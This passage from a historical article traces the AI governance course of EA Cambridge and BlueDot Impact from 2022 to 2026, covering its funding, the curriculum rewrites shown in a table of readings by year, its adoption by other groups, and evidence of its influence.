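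Both sides could be right. Suppose finishing the course is worth 100 points to a participant and finishing only the reading is worth 90, in line with Aldred's estimate. If 80 per cent of people finish with a group and 20 per cent finish alone, the average is 80 points with a group and 18 alone. Studying alone would do as well only if about 89 per cent of people finished. The example is crude, since it gives no points to people who stop halfway, and more than 20 per cent of those keen enough to study alone would probably finish. But it shows how participants can get nearly all the value from the reading and still need the meetings to finish it. It does not affect Aldred's advice, which was for people who would otherwise have waited for a course with no announced date.

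Participants in the summer round had rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 on average and the readings 7.5. Individual scores varied too much for this gap to show a clear preference.

The programme also put participants in contact with employers, which a reading list cannot easily do. The organisers gave employers access to a database of participants, with their permission. Jamie B reported in August 2022 that Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building team had made two offers that it would not have made without the database, and had hired one of the two people. Rethink Priorities had offered another participant a research fellowship. Other alumni, presumably of the early 2022 round, had gone to Redwood Research, to large software companies, or into further training in alignment. Jamie B thought there were probably more cases that the organisers had not tracked, but did not say whether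 any of these people had taken the governance track.

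## Later versions and wider use, 2022 to 2026

### A new organisation

The people who had run the programme in early 2022 founded BlueDot Impact in Cambridge that August, according to the organisation's *Who we are*. They had also run a course on alternative proteins, and BlueDot Impact explained in its first announcement that they wanted to work only on the courses. They had spent the previous few months working with teaching specialists to make the discussions more engaging, finding ways for participants to meet each other, and collecting opportunities for them to pursue afterwards.

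Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of just over $2 million to BlueDot Impact in June 2022, two months before BlueDot's founding date. The money would have paid for roughly ten more rounds of the same size and cost as that winter's alignment track. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the growth of longtermist effective altruism, not as spending on AI risk.

The name BlueDot Impact annoyed at least one reader who already knew a different BlueDot in biosecurity. The founders had discussed the clash with the other organisation and decided to go ahead. In 2026 BlueDot Impact was still telling people that it was not the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases or a note-taking app.

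BlueDot Impact's timeline dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, although the governance track had already run under EA Cambridge in early 2022. The 2023 date probably refers to BlueDot's own first governance round, held that July. BlueDot's first round, on alignment, ran from February to April 2023, and BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes it as the work of the same team as before. But the timeline also lists a 2022 course, which can hardly be BlueDot's own because the only known round that year started months before BlueDot existed. BlueDot therefore seems to have counted the early 2022 round as its own but left out the governance half.

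### The 2023 rewrite

BlueDot Impact (2023) invited applications by 25 June for a twelve-week course, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by four weeks for a project. Participants would spend about five hours a week, including an hour of Q&A with an expert, or about 60 hours in total, compared with at most 44 under the original plan for 2022. The organisers wanted people with policy experience, technical people who might use their skills in governance, and students or others early in their careers, but expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these groups. One person asked whether they could skip the online meetings because their English was weak, and was advised to work through the public curriculum alone.

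In the same announcement, BlueDot changed the programme's name from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. It gave no reasons but promised to explain them in another post within a week. The earlier fear that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it may have played a part, or the old name may have put off people in government, but these are guesses. By July 2026, BlueDot was using the term again, in a course named AGI Strategy that it recommended as the place to start.

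The 2022 curriculum was organized around four broad questions, but for 2023 BlueDot Impact arranged the material as a series of policy problems. Participants spent three weeks on machine learning, catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe, then studied standards and regulations for the most advanced systems, such as model evaluations and security requirements.

One country's rules do little to restrain developers in countries without them, so the next two weeks covered two ways of addressing this problem. A coalition of cautious countries could use export controls on hardware, better information security and suitable immigration policy to stay ahead in AI, then use its lead to reduce risks. Or the coalition could bring in more countries through treaties, with ways of checking compliance that protect each party's secrets. The seventh week covered other proposals, including better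 governance inside AI companies, slowing down AI now, and a "CERN for AI", modelled on the international physics laboratory near Geneva.

This order is more useful to someone advising a government, because each measure addresses a problem that the previous one leaves unsolved. But the two ways of closing the gap may conflict. If a group of countries cuts off a rival's supply of chips, the rival has less reason to trust a treaty those countries propose. The course gave each approach its own week, and BlueDot promised resources for examining both.

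*AI Governance Course*, the announcement of the first round, now opens with a note by its author that the course has since had "major updates". The reading list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* allows an estimate of how much changed. The table counts the list's 41 core readings by year, excluding one optional text and one that the reader had added.

| Week in 2023 | Subject | 2021 or earlier | 2022 | 2023 |
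|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Challenges in achieving safety | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Standards and regulations | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Non-proliferation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | International agreements | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Additional proposals | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | Careers | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 | 19 |

If the years are right, nineteen of the readings did not exist when the first round ended, and at most ten could have been in the November 2021 curriculum. Every text in the week on standards and regulations was new. One was *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose first author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Others, by Toby Shevlane and Beth Barnes, covered testing models for dangerous capabilities. Participants also read an explanation of ChatGPT and a news story about Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task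 with little supervision.

The careers week had changed least. Five of its six texts came from 2022, and the course team had written four of them. The team's essay on global vulnerability and its primer on governments also remained, as did Dafoe's research agenda, now among the miscellaneous proposals in week 7. The two versions were probably less alike than they look, because most of the known texts from 2022 are known only from the 2023 list, which omits anything BlueDot had dropped by then. BlueDot definitely dropped the 2021 overview of organisations working on long-term AI governance, which had been in week 7 of the earlier course.

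BlueDot also dealt with some of the practical problems of early 2022. At the beginning of 2023 it still did not know whether students had done the readings, and moving someone to another group by hand took five to ten minutes. By the end of the year students could tick off readings on a course website, BlueDot's own video-call system recorded attendance, and software handled group changes. BlueDot wrote that the same number of staff could now start a course every month instead of every four or five months. In May 2023 Stein-Perlman had complained that the governance curriculum had hardly improved, but that complaint was out of date within a few months.

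### Existing laws and resilience, 2024 and 2025

BlueDot published audio versions of many core readings, and the recordings from April and May 2024 show that the course had become broader since 2023. The 2023 course had gone straight from machine learning to catastrophic risks. BlueDot Impact (2024) began the new recordings with the case for AI: a McKinsey report on economic growth, a World Economic Forum report on good outcomes, and an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It told people to ask how realistic McKinsey's claims were and how Altman's position might affect his recommendations.

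The 2024 course also covered far more existing policy. Its recordings include summaries of the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order, a British plan for regulation, and a Carnegie Endowment report on how China makes its AI rules. BlueDot said it covered Chinese policy in a more structured way because it expected people to know less about it. This filled a gap in the 2022 primer, which had concentrated on the United States.

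Participants could also listen to three international texts: the OECD's principles, to which 43 governments had agreed; a UNESCO recommendation that all 193 UN member states had accepted; and the Bletchley Declaration from the British government's AI safety summit of November 2023. All three show that governments with very different interests can agree on a text about AI. None provides for inspectors or penalties, so they are much weaker than the verified treaties that participants had read about in 2023.

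BlueDot Impact also began to cover resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It assigned part of a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on AI and biology because it considered resilience an "under-discussed lever" for reducing AI risk. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast also included *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a paper co-written by BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi. How useful resilience is depends on whether a single bad deployment would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other systems and governments could contain the damage, strengthening them beforehand makes sense.

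BlueDot updated the course again in April 2025, but the summary in BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) repeats the 2023 one almost word for word, so it doesn't show what was new. A separate page from early 2025, also titled *AI Governance Course*, advertised material on how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity and defence, and on humans losing their role in making decisions.

There was also a five-day version of the course. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, it used an adapted form of the same curriculum and took about 15 hours, though the daily two hours of independent study and hour and a half of discussion add up to 17.5. Either figure is less than a third of the time for the twelve-week course.

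BlueDot Impact later closed the separate AI Safety Fundamentals website and moved everything under its own name. Its *Course website consolidation* gives three reasons: many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, one website was easier to maintain than several, and a single name made the connection between the courses clearer.

### Frontier AI Governance

BlueDot then planned a new set of courses around defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single one has to work perfectly. Some layers would stop people from building the most dangerous systems, and others would help society withstand attacks or adapt to advanced AI. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* acknowledges fierce disagreement about where to set the threshold for a dangerous system, but treats the need for each layer as settled and only its thickness as open to debate. Someone who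 thinks the risks are exaggerated would dispute that every layer is needed.

The governance course in this set is Frontier AI Governance, "frontier" meaning the most capable models. In July 2026, BlueDot listed it at 25 hours over five days or five weeks and recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By 22 November, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* page listed it at about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, with no earlier course required. This current figure fits the timetable of six units, each with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion, which total 36 to 42 hours. A Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance leads each group. BlueDot began hiring such people on short contracts in 2024, to lead five to ten groups each.

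The course no longer starts with three weeks of background. Its first unit, BlueDot Impact's *State of Play at the Frontier*, opens with a text on "takeoff speeds" (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and Dafoe's essay *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*. The unit also covers METR and Epoch, organisations that evaluate models and track AI progress, and companies' reports on their own models.

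In later units, participants map who has power over AI, compare rival visions of success, and argue against their own position. One unit is about governing AI during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. The fifth unit covers five disputed questions, such as how to treat powerful models that anyone can download, and who, if anyone, should slow down development. In a lesson list from 2026, three of the five were still marked as unfinished, including the one on the prospects for international governance, a subject that took up a whole week in 2023.

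In the last unit, participants write down what they now believe, three to five things that need doing, and what they will do. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* asks them to name the two or three uncertainties that would most change their minds, decide how they would spend a $1 million grant, and choose something to do in the next 30 days. They then ask others, or the AI model Claude, for the strongest argument that their plan is wrong. In 2022, the corresponding material was a set of career guides.

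The new course is harder to get into. BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* says that BlueDot rejects about 75 per cent of applicants, mostly because they want something the course doesn't offer, such as training in how companies should manage their own use of AI. The alignment track of early 2022 accepted about 76 per cent of applicants.

### Reading groups, universities and other courses

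The curriculum was public from the start, so anyone could teach it. Early in 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were using its curricula without much encouragement, but it did not say how many used the governance one. It had recently written some guidance for these groups, and BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a newer post for groups that run versions of its courses.

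The Toronto reading group may have used the 2022 version, and no other possible case is known. An undated invitation to an earlier meeting, *AI governance high energy reading group 2*, mentions the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a name BlueDot dropped in mid-2023. Everyone who attended could take on a role, such as presenting a text, summarising it or drawing a diagram of it.

Michelle Nie taught a course at Sciences Po, a French university, in 2024 and took much of the material for her slides from the 2023 curriculum. She released the slides and activities under a licence that lets other teachers adapt them if they credit her and share the result on the same terms.

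In 2023 or later, Harvard's AI safety student group made its own version of BlueDot's governance curriculum. One person worked through it alone and wrote about it in *Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections*. They had already taken a version of the alignment course at MIT, had become pessimistic that technical researchers would solve alignment in time, and hoped better governance could delay advanced AI.

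In autumn 2025 BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, ran a policy fellowship with a syllabus expanded from the Harvard version. The first full week included a 3Blue1Brown video on neural networks and a paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, both of which BlueDot had assigned in its first week in 2023. BASIS placed texts from 2025 before these. AIS Collab, another group, planned an introductory course based on BlueDot's policy curriculum.

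Two Canadian pages treat the course as preparation for more specialised study. *Canadian AI Policy Course* tells applicants that BlueDot's governance course gives them the minimum background they need, and AIGS, a Canadian AI governance and safety organisation, recommends taking BlueDot's course first. Neither page specifies which version of the course it means. They show that people outside BlueDot trusted the course to teach the basics but thought future Canadian policy staff would need more.

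### How much influence?

BlueDot has grown quickly. It reports raising $5 million in 2024, $25 million in 2025, and a total of $71 million by late 2026. By then it had moved its headquarters to San Francisco and had 20 staff, with plans for 50 within a year. It also reports having trained more than 10,000 people. Its participant totals do not always agree. In early 2024 it claimed over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, but its timeline lists only 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023. None of these figures is a count of governance students.

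The page for Frontier AI Governance lists 25 organisations where BlueDot's alumni work, including the European Commission, NATO, the United Nations and GovAI. The list covers alumni of any BlueDot course and includes no numbers, job titles or dates. Some alumni may have had their jobs before they enrolled, since the 2023 announcement welcomed people already working in AI governance. In those cases BlueDot did not help them get the job, though the course may have helped them do it better.

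BlueDot wrote in early 2024 that it was providing training materials on AI safety for British policymakers. It did not say who used them or whether any decision changed as a result.

Individual accounts are positive. One student told BlueDot that they could now hold their own in conversations with experts on AI governance. In the notes to a 2023 interview, *Getting started in AI safety & alignment w/ Jamie Bernardi*, Pour called AGI Safety Fundamentals crucial to his understanding of the field, but he seems to have taken the alignment track. BlueDot chose which student comments to publish, and Pour was introducing a guest whose course he admired. The best evidence from an employer is still Open Philanthropy's 2022 hire through the participant database, though it is unclear which track that person had taken.

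BlueDot rejected a high proportion of applicants in 2026, so it could compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be fairly similar, so a large difference in their later careers would be good evidence that the course caused it.

Some outside criticism concerns what comes after an introductory course. *Introducing Deep Dive*, the announcement of a more advanced AI policy course, argues that introductory programmes cover the basics well but leave many learners "lost at a crossroads", knowing the main ideas but lacking the depth to deal with international regulations and geopolitics. The announcement does not single out BlueDot, and the organisers had an interest in finding a gap that their own course could fill. But the Canadian courses are based on a similar judgement, and in 2023 Stein-Perlman and Wildeford had described the shortage of research programmes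 and permanent jobs.

BlueDot's newer course partly addresses the complaint. Participants leave with a written plan and can apply for grants to change careers or start a project. BlueDot says it has awarded $12.6 million in grants across all its subjects. The course draws mainly on American examples, so someone who plans to work on European regulation would still have to learn most of the law elsewhere.
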